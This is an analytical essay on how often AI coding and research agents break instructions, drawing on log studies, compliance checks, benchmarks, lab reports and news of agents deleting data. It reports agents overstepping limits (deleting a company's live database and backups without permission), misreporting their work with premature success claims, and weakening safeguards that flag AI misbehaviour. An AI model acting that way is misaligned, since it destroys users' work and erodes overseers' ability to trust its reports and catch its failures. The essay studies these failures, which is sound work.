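In open-ended work, a simple way to distinguish failures to follow instructions from poor judgment is to check whether the agent violated anything written in the task specification. If it didn't, but a competent person would still have acted differently, the problem is judgment.

The Personas task required a method of shifting a model's behavior by changing its weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent or can be combined, and at least one test on a behavior the agent had not trained for. The agent's paper addressed all three. Africa rejected the paper because the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits, used small datasets with little justification, and measured success partly by counting words typical of the trait it had trained. The task instructions did not prohibit any of this. The agent broke the formatting rules but roughly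 followed the instructions on the research question, although the research was poor.

The TabPFN task is harder to classify. It required the contribution to rest on what is special about this type of model. After several ideas failed, the agent recommended an alarm that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen found that this approach largely copied earlier work. The recommendation broke the requirement as written, but the agent had first tried to meet it, and the researchers required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. The agent's poor judgment came earlier, when it gave up on the model's internal signals after a few unsuccessful tests.

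Apart from the missing refine.ink report, the agents followed the instruction to get their drafts reviewed, but they missed its purpose. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its criticisms often matched those of the human experts. In one review, it called the Personas traits "hand-picked", as Africa later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not redesign the experiments.

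These examples suggest that judgment affected the outcome more than following instructions did. Cutting each paper to nine pages would have avoided automatic rejection, but neither author objected to the length, and the papers' scores would probably have been the same. The physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's runs in FrontierPhysics likewise blamed weak reasoning more often than missed instructions.

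A user can try to turn a matter of judgment into an instruction, for example by requiring tests on real data. The exploration rule, added after the pilots, tried to do this, but the agents still settled on an approach too early. One difficulty is that a rule can specify how long to explore but not how well, so an agent could spend the 48 hours running more weak tests.

### Why two runs give no failure rate

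Both final papers exceeded the page limit, but two runs are too few to estimate precisely how often agents do this. An agent that broke a rule in only 16% of runs would break it in both of two independent runs about 2.6% of the time (0.16²), so by the usual 95% standard, the true rate could be as low as 16%. One omission in two runs, as with refine.ink, is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 99%.

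Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because they assume the runs are a random sample. The researchers chose the two papers, and both main runs used the same model and harness with very similar instructions. If the page limit had been easy to miss in those instructions, both agents would probably have missed it.

The graders could also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that this could have affected the work and would like people who disagree to join future studies. These concerns apply mainly to the research scores. The evidence of broken formatting rules is less open to bias, because anyone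 can count a paper's pages.

Case studies are better at showing what can happen. The two runs show that an agent can manage GPU experiments for days with little help, and that an agent with ample time and money can still neglect a short, explicit rule. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues for testing agents on long, messy tasks like these because a high benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent can build a real product or carry out an experiment from start to finish.

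The detail comes from the logs, which Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent over a hundred hours reading. A study measuring a failure rate would need many more projects, several runs of each, a list of rules written in advance, and a record of whether each rule applied and whether anyone had waived it.

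## Coding agents in everyday use

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the tasks and nobody depended on the results. In everyday use, developers use agents on their own projects, add rules as they think of them, and have to deal with the results. Evidence about this use comes from conversation logs, code that agents contribute to public projects, and news reports of accidents.

### Finding failures in conversation logs

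Tang and colleagues looked through 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Of these, 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It had to record every breakdown it found, with word-for-word quotations as evidence. It produced 29,896 records, and many were wrong. Some flagged an agent's action even though the developer had not complained about it. Others marked a step as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the visible log.

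GPT-5.4 then checked each record against its quotations and rejected 46% of them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two researchers reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how thoroughly the procedure had found the genuine episodes in 30 sessions. The average rating was 1.77, where 2 meant it had caught them all. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the procedure on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and a similar mix of failures. The results therefore don't seem to depend much on which model is used.

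All of these checks cover only complaints that developers typed, so they can't reveal failures that developers missed or fixed without comment. This probably inflates the share of episodes about broken rules, because developers tend to complain about those but may quietly fix small coding errors in the editor.

### What developers objected to

The table shows how often each kind of failure appeared in the episodes. One episode can involve several kinds, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

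| Failure | All episodes | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
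| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Broken constraints were the most common complaint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. One agent, asked for a minimal database change to let a single column be empty, built a full migration process instead. GPT-5.4 labeled the cause of 73.68% of the broken constraints as the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. That label applies when no more specific cause fits, so it mostly restates the problem.

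Some of these constraints may never have been stated. In one episode, an agent setting up passwordless login changed the configuration of a cloud service and destroyed existing user data. It then made further changes that would have deleted the data again. GPT-5.4 labeled this as a broken constraint, but according to its description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. Failing to infer a rule is different from disobeying an explicit one. In a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's labels for what went wrong matched those of human experts 84% of the time.

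Many of the false reports were premature claims of success. One developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but in the next message the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column. From a log like this, a reader can tell that the report was wrong but not whether the agent skipped the check or ran one that missed the fault. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause in 48% of the episodes with a false report.

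Broken constraints made up a larger share of complaints in the terminal than in the editor, although, as calculated earlier, they were less frequent per message. The share was still 44.75% among the terminal sessions in SpecStory alone, so combining two datasets doesn't explain why it was larger. But people in the terminal and the editor used different agents for different kinds of work, so the comparison can't show that the terminal itself makes agents less likely to follow instructions.

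### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of the episodes, the failure led only to extra effort for the developer or a loss of trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, including deleted work and a release that an agent finalized without permission.

Severity was difficult to judge. The two researchers agreed on it in 71% of a sample, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels in 64%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also disagreed with each other, mainly over whether an episode involved wasted effort or minor damage. Both models labeled less than 2% of episodes as serious damage.

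The rate of damage was low partly because developers were watching. Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues argue that this protection will weaken as developers leave agents to work alone for longer. Their data offer some support. When agents caused damage, it affected the project's wider state, such as its branches or live website, in 31.03% of cases in the terminal and 12.70% in the editor. It affected something outside the project in 7.82% of cases in the terminal and 1.60% in the editor.

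### Fewer complaints, a larger share about broken rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaint episodes per message fell, while the share that involved broken constraints rose. It's tempting to conclude that agents broke rules more often as time went on. But the share depends on all the other complaints as well:

broken constraints per message = episodes per message × share involving a broken constraint

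Suppose developers complain ten times per hundred messages at first, and three of the complaints are about broken constraints. A year later they complain five times per hundred messages, and two are about broken constraints. Complaints about broken constraints have fallen by a third, but their share of all complaints has risen from 30% to 40% because other complaints fell faster.

Something like this probably happened. Tang and colleagues' fitted trend line falls by 0.000264 episodes per message per day, or about 0.12 over the 15 months. That is a very large drop compared with the averages for the whole period, which were 0.132 in the editor and 0.051 in the terminal. If the overall rate fell from 0.16 to 0.04, for instance, broken constraints' share of episodes would have had to quadruple for the number of broken constraints per message to stay the same. Tang and colleagues report trends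 in the shares but not in broken constraints per message, so the size of any fall remains uncertain.

Terminal sessions also became more common toward the end. They had fewer complaints per message, but a larger share of those complaints was about broken constraints. This shift would lower the overall complaint rate and raise the share about constraints even if agents behaved as before. Tang and colleagues therefore recalculated the shares separately for each setting. The share about broken constraints still rose in both, but the share about false reports, which had also risen overall, showed no statistically significant rise in either.

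A rising share suggests that agents improved faster at other things, such as writing correct code. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards working code more than following instructions because code is easier to check. Developers may also have written more rules over time, giving agents more to break. And a message may now trigger much more work than in early 2025, so a lower rate per message doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate per task.

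### Why half of all messages count as pushback

By September 2026, the SWE-chat dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from more than 700 repositories. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on 50.2% of messages. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found about five complaint episodes per hundred messages in terminal sessions.

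Most of this gap probably comes from what each team counted. Tang and colleagues counted episodes, each of which can span several messages, and dropped those without clear evidence of a failure. Baumann and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, label every message, and "actually, let's do X instead" counted as pushback even if the agent had done exactly what the developer first asked. The labels also contain errors. They told the model to lean toward pushback when a message contained words like "undo" or "wrong". Its labels matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The 50.2% is therefore better evidence of how much steering agents need than of how often they fail.

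Interruptions, which made up 4.5 percentage points of that total, include some clear failures to follow instructions. One developer asked Claude Code to update a README file, and it began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and resent the same request word for word. Other interruptions are closer to ordinary supervision. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of their last actions before an interruption. Many developers evidently read the plan and changed course before the agent could edit any code. Claude Code itself stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

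Estimates of how often agents make false reports depend heavily on definitions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 false reports per hundred sessions. Some of this tenfold gap may arise because some sessions contain several false reports and the two samples only partly overlap, but its size suggests that the teams also used very different criteria to distinguish honest mistakes from overselling.

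### How much of the agents' code survives

Baumann and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote with what developers eventually saved to their projects. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, which is a saved set of changes. Developers deleted or left out 29.8%, and an agent or developer had rewritten most of the rest.

A developer may discard code that followed instructions, for example after changing their mind or asking for a quick experiment. Surviving code can also break rules that nobody checked. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the developer wrote some of the code too. The agents may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have read it less carefully.

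In the April release of the dataset, 44.3% of agent-written code had survived. The rise to 59.4% may not mean that agents improved, because the sample also changed a lot. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Comparing the same developers and projects over time would better show whether agents had improved.

The dataset may be missing the worst sessions, because the logging tool doesn't publish a session if the developer abandons everything the agent did and never makes a commit. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each would have scored zero, the true average success rating would be 65.9 out of 100 rather than 73.2. The dataset also covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire.io, the company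 that makes the logging tool.

### Turning context files into checks on real commits

Checking commits can uncover broken rules that no developer complained about. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories. They wanted to check each instruction against the commits an agent made while that version of the file was in force.

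A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that the model classified as explicit, specific enough to act on, and checkable from the changed files. This excluded many rules about how to work, even clear ones such as "Run the linter", because running a linter (a program that checks code style) need not leave any trace in the code. In the shop's context file, the ban on comments would qualify, but the rule to run the tests after every edit would not.

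A second model then tried to write a script to check each instruction. It wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script was also right on at least 60% of those pairs. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions. Half of these instructions never applied to a commit in the dataset, because no agent had touched the relevant type of file. The final analysis covers the remaining 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks.

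### Always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, close to what Dang and colleagues found when they tested agents on real contributor rules. But this average describes very few individual instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, so the median was 100%. They never followed another 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% only some of the time.

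Small numbers explain only part of this split. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 26.3% of instructions applied to just one, so the compliance rate for those could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction in each of five commits, it would follow it every time or never in only about 9% of cases (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09).

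One plausible reason is that some instructions match agents' habits and others go against them. Voria and colleagues had no commits made without the instructions in the same projects, so they couldn't tell whether agents were following the instructions or acting out of habit. McMillan's experiment ruled out habit, and its agents often followed the rule in some functions but ignored it in others.

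Faulty scripts could also produce this pattern. A reviewer checked 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) faithfully tested the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which would make the script fail nearly every commit. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62.3% of all accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues tried to exclude such commits, but they matched files only by type or standard name, so some of them probably remained.

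If the sample's 28.7% fault rate held for all 2,053 final scripts, about 590 would be faulty. Even if all of them had wrongly returned "always" or "never", 88% of the remaining instructions would still be at one of the two extremes, so the split seems fairly robust to faulty scripts. The share of instructions that agents never follow is much less certain. Among the sound scripts, it could be as low as 12% if all the faulty ones had returned "never", or as high as 52% if they had all returned "always". The true share is probably well inside that range, since the known errors go in both directions.

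Even a script that accurately represented a rule could fail an agent for someone else's code. The scripts compared whole files before and after a commit but had no list of the lines the agent had changed. If a file already broke a naming rule, the agent could fail the check each time it edited that file, even if all its own code complied.

### Differences between instructions and agents

The table shows the results for each category with at least 40 instructions.

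| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Building only | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

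Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing. This was the only difference that held up when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with fewer than three or five commits. Rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, had the lowest average in the table, but only seven of them applied to at least five commits, too few to tell whether such rules are harder for agents to follow.

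Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's small lead over Claude Code remained significant in the stricter analyses, but its lead over Codex did not. These figures aren't a fair ranking because each agent worked in different projects under different context files, and Voria and colleagues did not adjust for the kinds of instructions in them. An agent whose users wrote many rules about testing would tend to score lower.

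Commits also leave out the conversation that led to them. If a commit breaks a rule, the developer may have told the agent to ignore that rule just this once, in which case the agent was following instructions. The agent may also have broken a rule in code that the developer fixed before committing, which the commit wouldn't show.

### When agents delete data

Accidents reported in the news are much more serious than the typical episode in the logs. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting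 a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days after the deletion.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a case in which an agent appears to have disobeyed a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent may also not have realized that the volume held live data, but that would not excuse the breach, because the rule required it to ask before any destructive action.

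The company's security had also failed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent found an access token that the company hadn't realized could be used to delete the volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* instead says that the agent was allowed to work with access to the live system. In either case, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored the rule.

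Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had decided on its own to delete the volume. This is weak evidence that it broke the rules knowingly, because the model wrote the explanation afterward and might have produced a similar text whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge also advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. The agent's trajectory from before the deletion would be better evidence.

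Another widely reported deletion seems to have been a technical mistake. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analyzing stock-options data and had to rebuild a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted files in the live project. This also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer could not recover the file history.

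SC Media UK doesn't mention any rule that the agent ignored. The agent was supposed to rebuild the testing environment and misunderstood which files were part of that environment. An instruction to delete nothing outside the test copy might not have helped, because a junction makes files stored elsewhere appear to be inside the folder. Running the agent without permission to change the live files would have been more reliable, and a backup on another machine would have limited the loss. These details are hard to verify because the story comes from a single Reddit post that the developer later deleted.

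Sometimes it isn't clear which kind of failure occurred. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, which he later recovered through Dropbox. Deleting the files went far beyond the request, but Claude could have overwritten them by accident or removed them on purpose, and its apology for "carelessness" fits either explanation.

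News reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended safely. Tang and colleagues' 11 episodes of serious damage amount to about one in every 1,900 sessions, but this may be an undercount, because developers who lose important data may stop typing to look for a backup, or decide not to publish the log. News reports also leave out nearly all harmless violations, even though an agent that ignored the same rule as the one at PocketOS but deleted an empty test database would have been just as disobedient.

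## How far open-ended work can be delegated

Most of the developers in Tang and colleagues' logs were watching when an agent went wrong, and they corrected it. Someone who delegates a whole project sees only the result. Whether delegating is worthwhile depends on how often the agent succeeds, how easily a person can recognize a bad result, and how much harm a bad result does if nobody notices it.

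### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task can report the results in two ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With three attempts at each task, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed at least once on 99% of tasks but all three times on only 51%.

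A mathematician who wants one valid proof and can check each candidate by computer can put up with many failures, so pass@k is the relevant measure. When a shop has an agent send out refunds every night, pass^k matters more because every run affects customers.

### Some tasks fail every time

In FrontierPhysics, each model made three attempts at each of 56 physics research projects. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts. It passed at least one of the three on only 44.6% of projects, compared with the roughly 62% expected if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.726³).

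The formula fails because p varies from task to task. Suppose one agent always passes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but with three attempts per task, the second agent would pass at least once on 88% of tasks, while the first would stay at 50%. Physics projects seem to fall between these two cases. Reviewers who read GPT-6 Astra's runs sometimes found the same mistake in all three attempts at a task.

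| Model | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in three | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4% | 44.6% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 23.2% | 30.4% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14.3% | 28.6% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.3% | 21.4% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | 3.6% | 3.6% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's six passes all came from the same two tasks, so retrying did not increase the number of tasks it passed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra had the same average, but extra attempts helped GPT-6 Sol twice as much, a difference of only four projects.

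As a rough model of further attempts, suppose that Claude Opus 5.5 can't do some projects at all and has the same chance of success on all the others. To match both of its observed figures, that chance would have to be 56%, and it would have to apply to 49% of projects. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed on about 49% of projects, whereas the independence formula predicts 96%. Real projects vary more gradually in difficulty, so the result of ten attempts would probably be somewhat above 49% but far below 96%.

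Success is also more repeatable when a model's passes cluster on the same tasks. You et al. don't report how many tasks each model passed on all three attempts (pass^3), but their totals put limits on it. GPT-6 Astra's 39 passes came from 17 tasks, so it must have passed at least five of them all three times, when fewer than one would be expected if passes were independent. Claude Opus 5.5's 46 passes came from 25 tasks, so it could have passed anywhere from zero to ten of them all three times. The model with the best average may therefore be the wrong choice for someone who needs a good result every time.

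### Retries need a reliable check

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. In FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right at least once on 35 of the 56 projects but passed overall on only 25. A user who reran the agent until the numbers came out right would accept at least ten papers that fail a requirement the physicist considered essential. In new research, the user wouldn't even have the correct numbers to compare against.

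Peer review is an even weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS twice tested its review process by giving the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent can produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten weak papers will be accepted. An acceptance is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

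Retries work much better when the check measures what the user wants. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. An automatic test scored each attempt on training speed and model quality, and the agents beat the human baseline. A failed attempt used some computing time, but nobody had to read it.

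### What it costs to check a project

Without such a test, a person has to review the work. Suppose an agent leaves V violations in an average project. A reviewer spends R hours on the project and catches a share c of the violations. Each one takes F hours to fix if the reviewer catches it and costs M hours if it slips through. The expected human cost of delegating is

R + V × [c × F + (1 − c) × M]

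Without a review, the cost is simply V × M.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. A project would take a developer 40 hours. A review takes six hours and catches 75% of violations, and each caught violation takes half an hour to fix.

| Violations per project | Hours lost per missed violation | Total hours without review | Total hours with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 15.5 |
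| 4 | 40 | 160 | 47.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 10.2 |

In the second row, a missed violation does so much harm that the developer would do better to write the code by hand than to delegate it, even with a careful review. An agent ten times better makes delegation worthwhile in every case. Review is then worth the time only when mistakes are serious, so a sensible developer would stop checking for stray comments but keep checking for weakened tests.

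Review also gives less assurance than it may seem to. If a project has four violations and a reviewer has an independent 75% chance of catching each one, the reviewer has only a 32% chance of catching all four (0.75⁴).

The catch rate is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Researchers can't calculate it from Tang and colleagues' logs, which include only the violations that developers noticed. They could measure it by planting known violations in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find. A reviewer can raise the rate by reading more, but this soon takes a lot of time.

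### Why a silent violation costs more than a crash

A user learns about a crash at once, but a silent violation of an instruction can go unnoticed while later work builds on it. Suppose an agent is working through a 20-step analysis. If step 3 crashes, someone has to repeat that step. If the agent applies the wrong filter at step 3 and nobody notices until the end, someone has to find the source of the error and may then have to repeat 18 steps.

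Silent violations can be much rarer than crashes and still waste more time overall. If 10% of runs crash and each crash wastes an hour, the average loss is 0.1 hours per run. If 2% of runs contain a silent violation that wastes 20 hours, the average loss is 0.4 hours. Users may also spend time reviewing sound runs, because they can't tell which runs need a review.

A recent case in mathematics shows how such errors spread. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated results on October 6. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. It revised 14 more the same day. The release also included formal versions of many proofs, in which a computer checks every step. Such a check would catch a sign error, but a person still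 has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Some silent violations weaken the checks meant to catch violations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A change like this makes every later violation less likely to be caught.

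### Two views of present error rates

On one view, agents' reliability lags behind their capability and limits how much work people can delegate. An agent that can do a task may not do it properly every time, and a user who can't predict the failures has to supervise every run, so the user's time becomes the bottleneck. More capable agents also get longer projects with more rules, which gives them more chances to break one. Benchmark results offer some support for this view. In ANCHOR, the best agent solved 43.6% of tasks but kept every constraint on only 19.0%.

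Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume researchers will delegate entire projects to AI and judge whether the results advance their work. In their shadow evaluations, the results did not advance the researchers' work.

The opposing view is that users can tolerate a high error rate if errors are easy to find. An agent can try many times, automatic checks can discard the failures, and next year's model will fail less often. Its supporters can point out that people also make mistakes at work, and that companies manage these with tests and reviews.

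The two sides disagree mainly about how well the work can be checked. The second view is clearly right about tasks like Prime Intellect's, where a program can score what the user wants. The first is more convincing for a research paper whose experiments run correctly but don't answer the question. A typical software project contains both kinds of work. For example, tests can verify that the shop's export command produces the right file, but not that the agent kept the code simple.

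### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, agents at the company completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

A success rate below half can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task would take three hours by hand, and the researcher does it personally whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends an average of about two hours at the October rate (0.33 + 0.54 × 3). If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is over three hours, and delegating loses time. In general, delegation pays when

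checking time < success rate × time to do the task by hand

For this task, the limit is about 41 minutes at the March rate and 83 minutes at the October rate.

Success rates vary even more by type of task than by month. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. If those rates applied to three-hour tasks, a researcher could spend over two hours checking the first kind before delegation stopped saving time, but only 45 minutes checking the second. The rule assumes that the check catches every failure, so violations that the check missed would lower all of these limits.

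This seems to favor the second view, since error rates that sound high are already tolerable for many tasks and are falling quickly. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. That would still help the researchers, but the higher rate would be weak evidence of how far delegation can extend.

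Some details in an earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), favor the first view. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the work that has no clear check. The November report used an updated method, which may treat such tasks differently.

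None of these figures measures whether the agents kept to their instructions.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". These opinions are compatible if the agents save a lot of time on work that is easy to check but are worse at choosing what to work on.

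Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so this is partial delegation. METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But this was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

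### Human steering at Google

Google's figures look less favorable to delegation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

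The 88% figure supports the first view only if the steering takes a lot of time. Steering can mean typing "use the existing date function" or rewriting half of a change. If most of it is short comments, an agent could save nearly all of the developer's time even on changes that count toward the 88%. Measuring the minutes people spend on each change would be a better test.

Google's figure does not contradict OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted changes to code, while OpenAI counted tasks that researchers had chosen to give an agent. OpenAI's count therefore leaves out work that nobody thought an agent could do.

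Google's accounts differ somewhat in emphasis. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a November interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug later AI systems. The lab may have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help with individual steps that had not yet sped up the work overall. In either case, scientists were still directing the work. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

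### What each view predicts for longer tasks

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, doubling a task's length would square its success rate. The tasks in OpenAI's longer group are about twice as long as those in its shorter group, so the 46% success rate on shorter tasks would imply about 21% on longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. In March, the rate on longer tasks was also higher than squaring would predict, at 13% instead of 5%. Agents may recover from some of their mistakes during longer tasks, or researchers may choose longer tasks more carefully.

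This counts against the simplest version of the first view, in which small errors inevitably add up until long tasks are almost certain to fail. The success rate on longer tasks also improved faster, rising from 57% of the rate on shorter tasks in March to 76% in October.

The views give different predictions for tasks of eight to sixteen hours, the next doubling in length. If the October ratio of 76% holds, agents would complete about 27% of these tasks unaided. If the success rate falls as a constant failure rate implies, they would complete about 12%. Under the second view, both numbers would also rise quickly as models improve.

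Longer tasks may be harder to check as well as to do, and the difficulty of checking matters more for the first view than the success rate does. A 16-hour task usually produces more code and more decisions than a two-hour one, and a reviewer has to examine them all. If review time grows in proportion to the work, better agents will shift people from writing to checking without freeing them from the project. If automatic checks take over most of the reviewing, the human hours per project should fall even as projects get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

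The most direct test for open-ended projects without a reliable check would be to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models. The first view predicts that agents will keep producing papers that experts reject, even as they get faster at the engineering, while the second predicts that better models will start to produce acceptable papers. But one good paper in ten attempts would do little to show that this work can be delegated, because an expert would still have to read all ten to find it.
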